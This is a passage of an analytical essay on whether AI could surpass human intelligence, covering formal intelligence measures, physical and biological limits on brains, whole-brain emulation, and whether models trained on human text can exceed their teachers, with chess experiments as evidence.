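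Even a small distance from the maximum might matter. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 is a tiny gain on Hutter's scale, but if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − Υ), where Υ is the score on that scale, the same step goes from 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but notes that a slight advantage could decide the outcome when agents compete, as split seconds do in a race. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K, since an environment that is simple to describe in one language may be complicated in another. So the measure has an upper bound, but it doesn't determine how far below that bound humans are.

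Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, uses a different measure to argue that a machine could not design one more intelligent than itself. His agents only list the mathematical facts they know, and he ranks them by the *ordinals* they can recognise. Ordinals extend counting past infinity, so ω comes after all the whole numbers, then ω + 1, and so on. Programs can represent many ordinals, and an agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those it knows programs for.

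Alexander then supposes that agent A knows the code of agent B and knows that B believes only truths. A can write a program that lists every ordinal B recognises. Because A knows B is truthful, A knows that everything on the list is an ordinal, and so that the program itself represents a larger one. A therefore recognises an ordinal larger than all of B's, which by definition makes A more intelligent. If a designer knows its machine's code and knows that the machine believes only truths, the machine must be less intelligent than the designer.

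He also proves a version that does not depend on accepting the measure, which is that there can be no infinite chain of agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. This result does not restrict the extension premise, because such a chain can have any finite length, and getting from human level to AI+ may take only a few generations.

The first result assumes more than it seems to. A designer who has a machine's code may not know that the machine is truthful, and makers of trained networks cannot guarantee that theirs are, since their models make mistakes. The opacity that makes a system hard to improve therefore also helps it fall outside the theorem. Alexander himself points to another gap. Two designers could each write part of a machine and keep that part secret, and the machine could then rank above both because neither would know its full code.

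The agents also have unlimited time to reason, and they know every logical consequence of what they know. Real thinkers do not. Aaronson notes that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. A machine that found in an hour a proof its designer would need a million years to find could still rank below the designer on Alexander's measure, even though its output could show it to be far more intelligent.

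### Many dimensions, bodies and societies

Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. Squirrels remember where they put thousands of acorns, which no person can do, and calculators do arithmetic better than anyone. He argues that every mind has strengths and weaknesses, that engineers always face trade-offs, and that no machine will do everything better than humans do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others.

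Kelly's argument is a weak reason to expect a ceiling, since he predicts machines that exceed people in many dimensions. Chalmers's argument can be applied to one ability at a time, so it could hold for mathematics even if it failed for conversation. Trade-offs between abilities are also less strict for a system that can call on specialised programs, as a person uses a calculator, and the system and its programs together can count as one intelligent system.

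Kelly then argues that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence is probably finite too, and asks why humans could not be at the maximum. But a finite limit can be far above the human level. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, but light travels about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

In his 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected that intelligence depends on constant interaction between a body and the world, so it could not grow explosively inside an isolated computer. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a global network of people, computers and other technologies. In a 2017 passage quoted in Mind Matters (2018), Chollet similarly argued that human intelligence needs built-in expectations about having hands, a mouth and moving eyes.

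Heylighen's argument sets conditions on how AI could surpass us, but it does not establish a ceiling at our level. Developers can connect an AI to cameras, robots, laboratories and other people, and a human-level AI would probably already have such connections. If the larger network is what becomes superhuman, it is still uncertain whether its human members are essential. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme (2026) is likewise sceptical of a recent *Science* essay about collective superintelligence among AI agents. Joining many human-level systems might therefore produce AI+, but their number alone does not guarantee it.

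### A limit or a local peak

Chalmers argues against a human ceiling, saying that evolution would hardly have stopped exactly at a limit. Natural selection favours greater intelligence only while it leads to more descendants, so the growth of human intelligence could have slowed for reasons unrelated to how intelligent a mind can be. Nick Bostrom has suggested that we may be close to the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because the first species to reach that level would have started one before evolution could make it much more intelligent.

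The reply makes a coincidence look unlikely but does not rule it out. The reply would fail if intelligence became rapidly harder to increase just above our level, for any kind of mind. The range of human ability is some evidence against this, because the best mathematicians could not be so far ahead of the average person if the average person were almost at a limit. But this is little evidence about how much further intelligence can increase beyond the best mathematicians.

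Chalmers also distinguishes a limit on all intelligence from a *local maximum*. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will eventually reach the top of a hill and stop, even if a mountain is a mile away. Evolution works like this walker, because each generation has to survive with small changes to what it inherited. Human brains might be at the top of such a hill, so that every small change makes them worse, while quite different designs could do much better.

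Developers might also get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes the system worse, if they only made small changes to one kind of network. But they can start again with a different design, accept a worse system for a while, or combine ideas that never occurred together in nature. An emulated brain would start at the same local maximum as the brain it came from, so this is a more serious obstacle to improving emulations than to improving trained networks.

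## What physics and biology say about the limits of brains

Neuroscientists have measured many of the things that might keep a brain from improving, including its energy supply, wiring and heat. Some of these constraints apply to any computer, while others apply only to an organ that has to fit inside a skull and run on energy from food.

### Neurons and the energy to run them

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, fewer than the 100 billion long given in textbooks. The method dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample of them. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the estimate against criticisms of the sample size and the method.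 An error of 10 or 20 percent would make little difference here. It matters more that the human brain has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the split between the cerebral cortex and the rest of the brain is also ordinary for a primate.

Our ancestors therefore seem to have reached human intelligence largely by enlarging a standard design. *Messing with the mind* reports that braincase volume grew from roughly 450 to 1,350 millilitres over about three million years, during which bodies grew too. The change may have been simple to make. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes it mainly to the brain continuing to grow at its fast foetal rate into early infancy, which required changes in the activity of only a few regulatory genes. But braincases have shrunk since the Upper Paleolithic,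 the last part of the Old Stone Age. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 skulls from that period.

More neurons do not guarantee more intelligence, because their location also matters. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. All but about 6 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

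Neurons use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, compared with 2 to 10 percent in other vertebrates, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If each neuron uses about the same amount of energy, as that paper's title suggests, then 10 percent more neurons would need another 2 watts, or about 40 kilocalories a day, the energy in half a slice of bread. That is trivial now, but it mattered to foragers who were often short of food, and it mattered even more for babies, whose brains account for 60 percent of their energy use.

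A machine can use far more energy than an animal can get by foraging. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains, though its owners have to pay for the electricity.

Upright walking keeps the birth canal narrow, which long limited the size of a newborn's head. Caesarean sections have loosened that limit for people, and it does not apply to machines.

### Wiring, delay and heat

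A larger brain needs longer wiring. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman writes in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) that the human brain has more than 100,000 kilometres of connections. He argues that any intelligent system is limited by how much information it can combine and compare with its memories in a short time, and that the brain's architecture and signal delays set that limit.

The journalist Douglas Fox made the case for a nearby ceiling in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). He considered four ways to improve a brain and found a cost in each:

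- Adding neurons makes the brain larger, so signals have further to go.
- Adding connections takes up space, which also pushes neurons apart.
- Thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, are faster but use more energy. They also take up more room, and Fox pointed out in Scientific American's *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011) that a million fatter axons push parts of the brain further from each other.
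- Smaller neurons would save space, but thin axons are noisy. Tiny gates in an axon's membrane sometimes open at random, and in a very thin axon a few of them can set off a false signal.

He uses the elephant to illustrate the drawback of size. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

Fox's argument explains why each evolutionary improvement to the brain would involve a trade-off, but it does not show how much improvement is still feasible. The argument also depends on the properties of axons. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so crossing 15 centimetres of brain takes at least 1.5 milliseconds. Electrical signals in computer wiring travel at about half the speed of light and could cross a 100-metre hall in less than a microsecond.

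Machines have a wiring problem too. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, both stores the strength of a connection and does the calculation that uses it. Most chips keep a network's parameters in separate memory and have to fetch them for each calculation. In an online essay, *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimated how much energy this would take for a network the size of the brain. If a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI runs on, had to read all the connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away, each complete read would use almost 3,000 joules, so a hundred reads per second would take about 300 kilowatts. This makes very large networks expensive to run and constrains data centres, but engineers can respond with more power, better memory or smaller networks.

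Shrinking a brain would shorten its wiring, but the same heat would then have to leave through a smaller surface. Cannell calculated that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would give off 100 times as much heat per square centimetre. He thinks the need for cooling partly explains why the brain is larger than physics requires. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* replied that a fluid can carry heat from a small core to a large radiator. One of them calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 10 by 10 centimetres could remove about 400 megawatts if it warmed from freezing to boiling point, far more than blood could. Pumps and chillers let data centres run at power densities that would overheat a brain.

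### How close the brain comes to the physical limit

There is a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total number of possible arrangements of a system and its surroundings shrink, so the surroundings have to make up for the loss by absorbing heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that erasing one bit can release:

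E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At the body's 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared this limit with estimates of how much the brain computes. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. After interviewing more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. He stressed that neuroscientists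 have reached no consensus and that the right software might be very hard to create.

Landauer's limit allows 20 watts to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. That is about seven million times the figure of 10^15 operations per second for the brain, but an operation on two 8-bit numbers normally erases at least 8 bits, and the most efficient current circuits for multiplying such numbers erase about 512. At 512 bits per operation, a machine running at the limit could do about 14,000 times as many operations as a brain on the same power. In theory a computer could also work *reversibly*, keeping enough information to run every step backwards, and then it would have to erase almost nothing. Landauer's limit therefore does not fix the most that 20 watts can compute, although nobody has built a useful reversible computer.

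Cannell argued that the real gap is far smaller still, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what is practical for its size. He gave three main reasons. First, random thermal motion flips a bit stored with the minimum energy about half the time, so a reliable bit needs around 50 times as much. Second, synapses work with varying quantities of charge, not ones and zeros, and he calculated that a precise synapse needs about 100,000 charged particles per signal. Third, wiring uses energy for every nanometre a bit travels. He estimated 0.1 to 1 watt each for the brain's wiring and its synapses, not far below what the brain uses. He concluded that machines would reach human level only after using up most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency, so progress beyond it would be slow.

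*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* responds to each point. A computer can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, so it only has to lose Landauer's minimum, no matter how reliable the bit is. A machine can multiply digitally, and the minimum energy physics allows for that is nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which he said include the brain and are the only kind people know how to build. He conceded that he should always say so.

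Even with the qualification, the claim about wiring drew strong objections. A contest offered prizes for technical criticism of Cannell's essay, and one winner, writing as spxtr, calculated from the specifications of an ordinary coaxial cable that it would lose about 0.05 femtojoules (million-billionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre. Cannell had put the lower bound at about 10. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, objected to Cannell's picture of a wire as a row of tiny cells that copy a bit from one to the next. The voltage in a short wire rises along its whole length at once, so no copying takes place. The contest's organiser reported in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had begun very sympathetic to Cannell and ended "much more skeptical", though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. He called himself a layman, but the figure for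 the cable is hard to reconcile with Cannell's bound.

The extension premise depends little on who is right about efficiency, because efficiency is work per joule and a machine can use more joules. One commenter pointed out that birds fly a long way per calorie, but planes burn far more fuel and cross the Atlantic much sooner. By Cannell's own estimate, if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, 1,000 of the GPUs available in 2021 could run about 1,000 brain-sized minds on roughly a kilowatt each. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt costs about $880 a year, far less than a salary. Cannell expected smooth progress leading to a singularity in about 2048, so he was arguing against a sudden leap, not against AI+.

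The essay also does not consider the quality of the brain's software, meaning the methods of thinking that a person learns. A commenter brought up the mathematician John von Neumann, and Cannell denied that he was orders of magnitude more productive than other people. But AI+ does not require a gain that large, and von Neumann's work evidently took no more energy than an ordinary brain uses.

### Why evolution did not go further

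Natural selection has been adjusting brains for hundreds of millions of years. If a small change made people more intelligent with no drawbacks, the people who had it should have left more descendants, and the change should already be common. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, called this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes to enhance a human being should be able to explain why people did not evolve that way already. If nobody can, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

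The psychologist Thomas Hills concluded from such trade-offs that a drug might improve one ability but would not improve thinking overall, and that a "supermind" was therefore unlikely (reported in EarthSky, 2011).

Bostrom and Sandberg think the challenge has good answers in three kinds of case. In the first, the trade-off has changed. A brain that used more energy would have been a burden on the savannah, but many people today would be glad to burn more calories.

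In the second case, people want something that evolution did not select for. For example, people can value greater mathematical ability even though it might never have led to more children, which would explain why most people have only a modest amount of it.

In the third case, evolution could not have produced the improvement. Proteins work in water with weak chemical forces, so no animal could grow a silicon chip. Evolution can also get stuck at a design that no small change improves, or have too little time to spread a useful mutation. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. With a 10 percent advantage, it needs only 2,300 years.

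All three answers apply to a machine in a data centre. It has plentiful power, its makers choose what to train it for, and it is made of materials that evolution could not use. The challenge is stronger against attempts to alter an emulated brain, but a change that failed in nature because it required too much food or made the head too large for the birth canal might still work in software.

### Differences between people

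Human ability varies widely, which is evidence against a ceiling at the average, and part of that variation correlates with brain size. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so size accounts for about 11 percent of the variation. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than the mean, bigger than about five in six people's, score on average about 5 IQ points above the mean, though individual scores vary widely.

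Genes also account for some of it, through many small effects. A 2018 study by James Lee and colleagues compared DNA and years of schooling in about 1.1 million people and found 1,271 genetic variants associated with more or less education. The typical variant made a difference of less than two weeks of school. Scores that add up variants across the whole genome explained 7 to 10 percent of the variation in cognitive test performance.

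Because many variants each have a small effect, nobody has close to all the favourable versions. Suppose 1,000 variants mattered equally, each came in two equally common versions, and their effects added up. Everyone inherits two copies of each, so the average person would have 1,000 favourable copies out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above average, while the person with the most favourable copies among the eight billion alive would be only about six above.

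The same calculation applied to height shows why that result shouldn't be taken literally. Many small genetic differences also affect height, and a man 45 standard deviations taller than average would be nearly five metres tall. His skeleton and heart would fail long before he reached that height. Geneticists have observed that genetic effects roughly add up within the normal range, but no data show that this holds far outside it. Some of the variants also do harm. One version of the gene for apolipoprotein E may protect children's mental development, but it raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age. And part of the link between genes and schooling exists because parents provide their children's homes as well as their genes.

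The genetic evidence makes it likely that a human brain could be somewhat better than any that has existed, but doesn't show by how much. This evidence sets no limit on a trained network, which has no genome and whose makers can change its size and design directly.

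## Improving an emulated brain

Emulation might be the easiest way to find out how much a human brain can be improved. An emulated brain would not be limited by the skull, the birth canal or the need for food, and researchers could undo any harmful change. However, Chalmers wrote that emulation alone would not be enough to reach AI+, meaning AI above human level, and that some other path would have to supplement it.

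### From tissue to program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a detailed plan after a workshop of neuroscientists and computing experts in Oxford. Technicians would treat a dead brain with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into slices, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Most of the workshop participants thought the images would need to show details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at a similar resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

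Software then lines up the slices, traces each neuron through them and marks the synapses. People check and correct the tracing, a step called proofreading. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopy reveals little about the brain's chemistry, so researchers also have to estimate how strong each synapse is and how easily each neuron fires, partly from recordings of living brains.

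In the last step, a program calculates what every neuron does from one instant to the next. The simplest models add up a neuron's incoming signals and make it fire when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models track the electric currents through the neuron's membrane. The program also needs a simulated body and surroundings, since a brain without senses or muscles would have little to process or control.

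*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes other routes to a working copy of a brain. Tiny devices might replace a living person's neurons one at a time, or a scanner might record a brain without harming it, though no such scanner is in prospect.

None of these improvements requires anyone to know how the brain thinks. Emulation takes a lot of knowledge about how a piece of cortex is built and responds to signals but little about why it is built that way, a distinction Sandberg and Bostrom make.

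### Why a better copy is not a cleverer one

Sandberg and Bostrom treat a brain as a system with a state x that changes over time. Its next state depends on its present state and its inputs I, and its output O depends on its state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model emulates a brain if it follows the same rule from nearly the same starting state. Improving the emulation means bringing its rule and starting state closer to the brain's. When both match, the emulation produces the same outputs as the brain, including its mistakes. If a mathematician could not have proved a theorem in a year, a perfect emulation of her could not prove it in a simulated year.

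Greater accuracy helps at first. Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in brain emulation. At one of the middle levels, the emulation shows only basic brain activity, such as waking or deep sleep. At the next, it behaves and learns as people in general do, and at the one after that, it resembles one particular brain more than any other. So greater accuracy can turn a useless model into a human-level one, and then into one that resembles a particular person. The higher levels concern whether the emulation could fill the person's social role, whether it is conscious and whether it is the same person, not whether it is more capable.

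Brains are also noisy, so once a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own random variation, nobody could tell its behaviour from something the original might have done. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied that emulation needs only an approximation within the range of ordinary fluctuations.

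### More speed, more copies, longer days

Suppose a laboratory has an emulation of a good researcher. The laboratory could run it on faster hardware and make copies without understanding how it works. Ten thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do a million person-years of thinking every year.

Chalmers imagined a much more extreme being, one that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. He thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so to match this, a team of emulations as large as the project's would have to run about 160 million times faster than people. A single mind would have to run hundreds of times faster still.

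An emulation could hardly run at 160 million times human speed. Signals take at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a human brain, so at that speed they would have to cross the computer in less than 10 picoseconds, and light travels only about 3 millimetres in that time. At 100 times human speed they would have 15 microseconds, enough for light to travel 4.5 kilometres.

The smaller speed-up would still be impressive. If "hundreds of geniuses" means 500 people, the Manhattan Project used 2,500 person-years of their time, and the ten thousand copies could do that much thinking in about 22 hours. But the project also had to build factories to make plutonium and enriched uranium, and faster thinking would not have sped up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

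Running an emulation faster and running more copies of it help with different kinds of work. If a problem takes one person ten years of thought, a single copy at 100 times human speed would need about five weeks. Ten thousand copies at human speed might still need ten years if each step depends on the one before.

The hardware would be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues put the memory needed for a simulated mouse neuron at 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them would fill the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 leading 2025 AI chips, at 288 gigabytes each. Ten thousand copies would need 45 to 90 million chips. Cannell's much lower figure, about one chip per mind, assumed that people had learned what is still unknown about how the brain works, and copying a brain does not provide that knowledge.

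Emulations could also work longer hours. A person who works 2,000 hours a year might manage 5,840 as an emulation, by working 16 hours every day without commuting or falling ill. A faithful emulation would still need sleep, but the laboratory could save a copy of it when rested and restart from that copy whenever it tired. The restarted copy would not remember the previous session, so it would depend on notes. Starting every session rested could raise the average quality of the work, but not above the person's own best.

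By Chalmers's definition, all of this increases the amount of work done but not intelligence. He conceded in 2012 that the boundary between the two is hard to draw and partly a matter of how the terms are defined. He also expected that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, the economist Robin Hanson counted cultural development, along with rising IQ scores, as a source of growing intelligence. Chalmers's main objection was that such growth is slow. At the past rate of three points a decade, IQ scores would rise only 90 points in 300 years. Emulations would weaken that objection, since they could fit centuries of research into a year. If intelligence belongs to whole societies, a million extra researchers would make a society more intelligent, even if no single mind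 in it were cleverer than the cleverest person today.

### Choosing whom to copy and pooling the results

Emulating an outstanding physicist instead of an average person would close most of the gap between human level and AI+, and emulating outstanding people from several fields would close slightly more. A collection of emulations that sent mathematical questions to a great mathematician and legal questions to a great lawyer would match the best person in each field. Counted as one system, it would be more capable overall than anyone alive, although it would not outperform the best specialist in any field.

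Pooling many attempts at the same problem could go further. Sandberg and Bostrom expect copies of the same brain to behave differently because of noise. Suppose a mathematician has a one in 1,000 chance of spotting the key to a proof on any given day. If 10,000 copies work for a day, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99 percent. By Chalmers's behavioural standard, the group can do in a day what the original almost never could.

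Pooling suggestions from many copies of an emulated brain works only where there is a way to check which suggestions are right. With a political strategy, nobody might be able to tell which of 10,000 suggestions was right. Pooling also doesn't help with ideas far beyond the person who was emulated. If each copy had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding an idea, 10,000 copies would still fail 99.999 percent of the time.

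Merging what the copies have learned would be harder than comparing their answers. Copies could read one another's reports, but to give one copy another's memories directly, researchers would have to know which synapses had changed and what the changes meant. The K2 Team could combine the parameters of five versions of its network in minutes, but those versions had identical wiring. Living brains grow and prune connections as they learn, so the wiring of two copies would gradually diverge, and nobody has shown that averaging the two copies would produce a working mind.

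### Editing with a backup

Researchers could also change the emulation itself, test it, and restore the saved version if it got worse. Chalmers mentions modifying emulated brains to increase their intelligence but does not say how. Researchers could use trial and error without understanding how the brain works, just as people bred cattle without understanding genetics. A successful edit would produce a better mind, not just more work from the same one.

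The difficulty is the number of possible edits. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses. If each test took one simulated day, ten thousand copies at 100 times human speed could run a million tests per calendar day. At that rate, testing a change to each synapse in turn would take about 270,000 years. Most of those changes would also have effects too small to detect.

Coarser edits are more promising. A detailed emulation would include settings such as how strongly the neurons in one region respond to dopamine, or how quickly synapses there change with experience. With 1,000 such settings, there are about 500,000 pairs to adjust. Suppose the same emulation's score on an intelligence test typically varies by four points from run to run. Averaging 250 runs would reduce the uncertainty to about a quarter of a point, which is small enough to detect a one-point improvement. Adjusting every pair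 in one direction and testing each 250 times would take about four months. The experiment would be better controlled than any with living people, because every run could start from an identical mind that had never seen the test.

A one-day test could miss slow damage, such as a personality change or seizures that begin years later. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would go through ten simulated years in about five weeks, so researchers could check the best candidates for this damage before relying on them.

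Nobody knows how far such gains would add up. Chalmers thinks designers are unlikely to get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, because intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways and because designers can jump to a promising but quite different design. Both points are somewhat weaker for an emulated brain, because more ways to vary also means more edits to test, and researchers would need some idea of what a better design looked like before they could jump to it.

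Many people would also object to the method. Each failed edit might produce a suffering or deranged person, and deleting the result might be killing someone. Chalmers thinks that if simulated minds were conscious, switching off a whole world of them would be genocide. If laboratories refused to run such experiments for that reason, that would be a defeater.

### What researchers have emulated so far

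Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a whole-brain emulation only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons and an accurate map of their connections. They found no simulation of any animal that scored highly on all ten features they rated.

The nematode *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and was first mapped in 1986, shows how much a wiring map leaves out. In one experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effects on the others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what researchers would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Recent models reproduce basic sensing and the worm's zigzag crawl. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, can simulate basic movement, but learning remains a goal.

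Fruit fly research is further ahead in some ways. Models that use the complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain have correctly predicted how its neurons respond during feeding and grooming. A map published in *Nature* in June 2026 covers the fly's entire nervous system and how it interacts with the body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

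In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. According to Carboncopies, a foundation for emulation research, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. In response, the foundation asked for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues published their worm-driven fly two weeks after the announcement. Their result makes walking alone poor evidence of an upload.

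The largest detailed reconstruction of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. That is $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. AI tools are cutting the cost quickly, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest ones make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds.

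The largest mapped sample of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully proofread 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure, because recording requires a living brain, while mapping can be done slowly on dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to larger brains. An early human emulation made this way might behave like people in general without preserving what made the scanned person exceptional, which would defeat the purpose of copying a great physicist.

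The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected to Chalmers that neurons constantly adapt, so a simulation of fixed parts would fail. Chalmers answered that a program could simulate the adaptation too by adding more detail of the same kind. Nobody has yet simulated this adaptation across a whole brain, even a worm's.

Chalmers allowed up to three centuries for human emulation, including a century for simulating the body and its surroundings. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, thinks it is "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the goal. By the time anyone can edit an emulated person, developers will have had decades to improve trained networks, so whether AI passes human level will probably depend on those networks.

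## Whether a system trained on human work can surpass the people it learned from

Pretraining scores a network on how well it predicts text, most of which people wrote. The score gets worse whenever the network's predictions differ from what people wrote, even when the text is wrong. The best possible result therefore seems to be a perfect imitation of people, which is the simplest reason to expect trained networks to level off near human level.

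### What a perfect imitator learns

Suppose the same arithmetic problem appears many times in the training text. Sixty percent of the writers answer it correctly, 25 percent make one particular mistake and 15 percent make another. If the network gives the three answers probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 percent, its average loss, the measure of error used in pretraining, is 0.94. If it gives the correct answer 90 percent and each mistake 5 percent, its average loss rises to 1.26. Training therefore pushes the network towards the proportions in which people actually answer, mistakes included. The 0.94 is irreducible loss, which no amount of compute or data removes.

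The network has learned how a whole population answers, not just how its average member does. The text before an answer gives clues about the writer. A correct answer is more likely after a page of careful algebra than after a page of blunders, so a network that predicts well has to answer like a good mathematician in some contexts and a bad one in others.

Models usually produce text by *sampling*, which means picking each token at random according to the probabilities they have learned. In the arithmetic example, sampling gives the correct answer 60 percent of the time, the same rate as the population. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If each teacher is equally likely to have answered each question, a model that has learned perfectly and then samples will score the average of its teachers' scores, which can never exceed the best teacher's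 score. With teachers who score 40, 50 and 60, it scores 50.

Under those assumptions, the worry is provably correct. But a model does not have to choose its outputs by sampling, and some real teachers write more than others about a given topic.

### Cancelling errors

Developers can make a model favour its likelier answers by lowering a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. At 0.5, the probability of the correct answer in the example rises from 60 to 81 percent, and close to 0 the model picks it every time. Choosing the likeliest answer works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the text, and it can be right more often than any one of them.

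A model can find the correct answer even when most of its sources are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each believed a different mixture of true and false ones. They trained a small language model on 10 million paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it chose its most likely answer, but close to 20 percent when it sampled from its possible answers. Choosing the most likely answer worked because about 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 were scattered over many false answers.

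Combining many people's answers fails when most of them make the same mistake. If 60 writers out of 100 share a false belief and 40 know the truth, a model that samples answers as often as the writers give them is right 40 percent of the time, and a model that picks the most likely answer is always wrong. In 1900 nearly every physicist assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone, so a vote among them would not have produced relativity.

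### The chess experiments

Chess ratings can be used to measure how far error cancelling goes. Zhang and colleagues used a database of about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters each to predict the written record of a game, one character at a time. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

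At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 percent, so the network capped at 1000 played much better than every player it learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither network exceeded its cap, as the theorem predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

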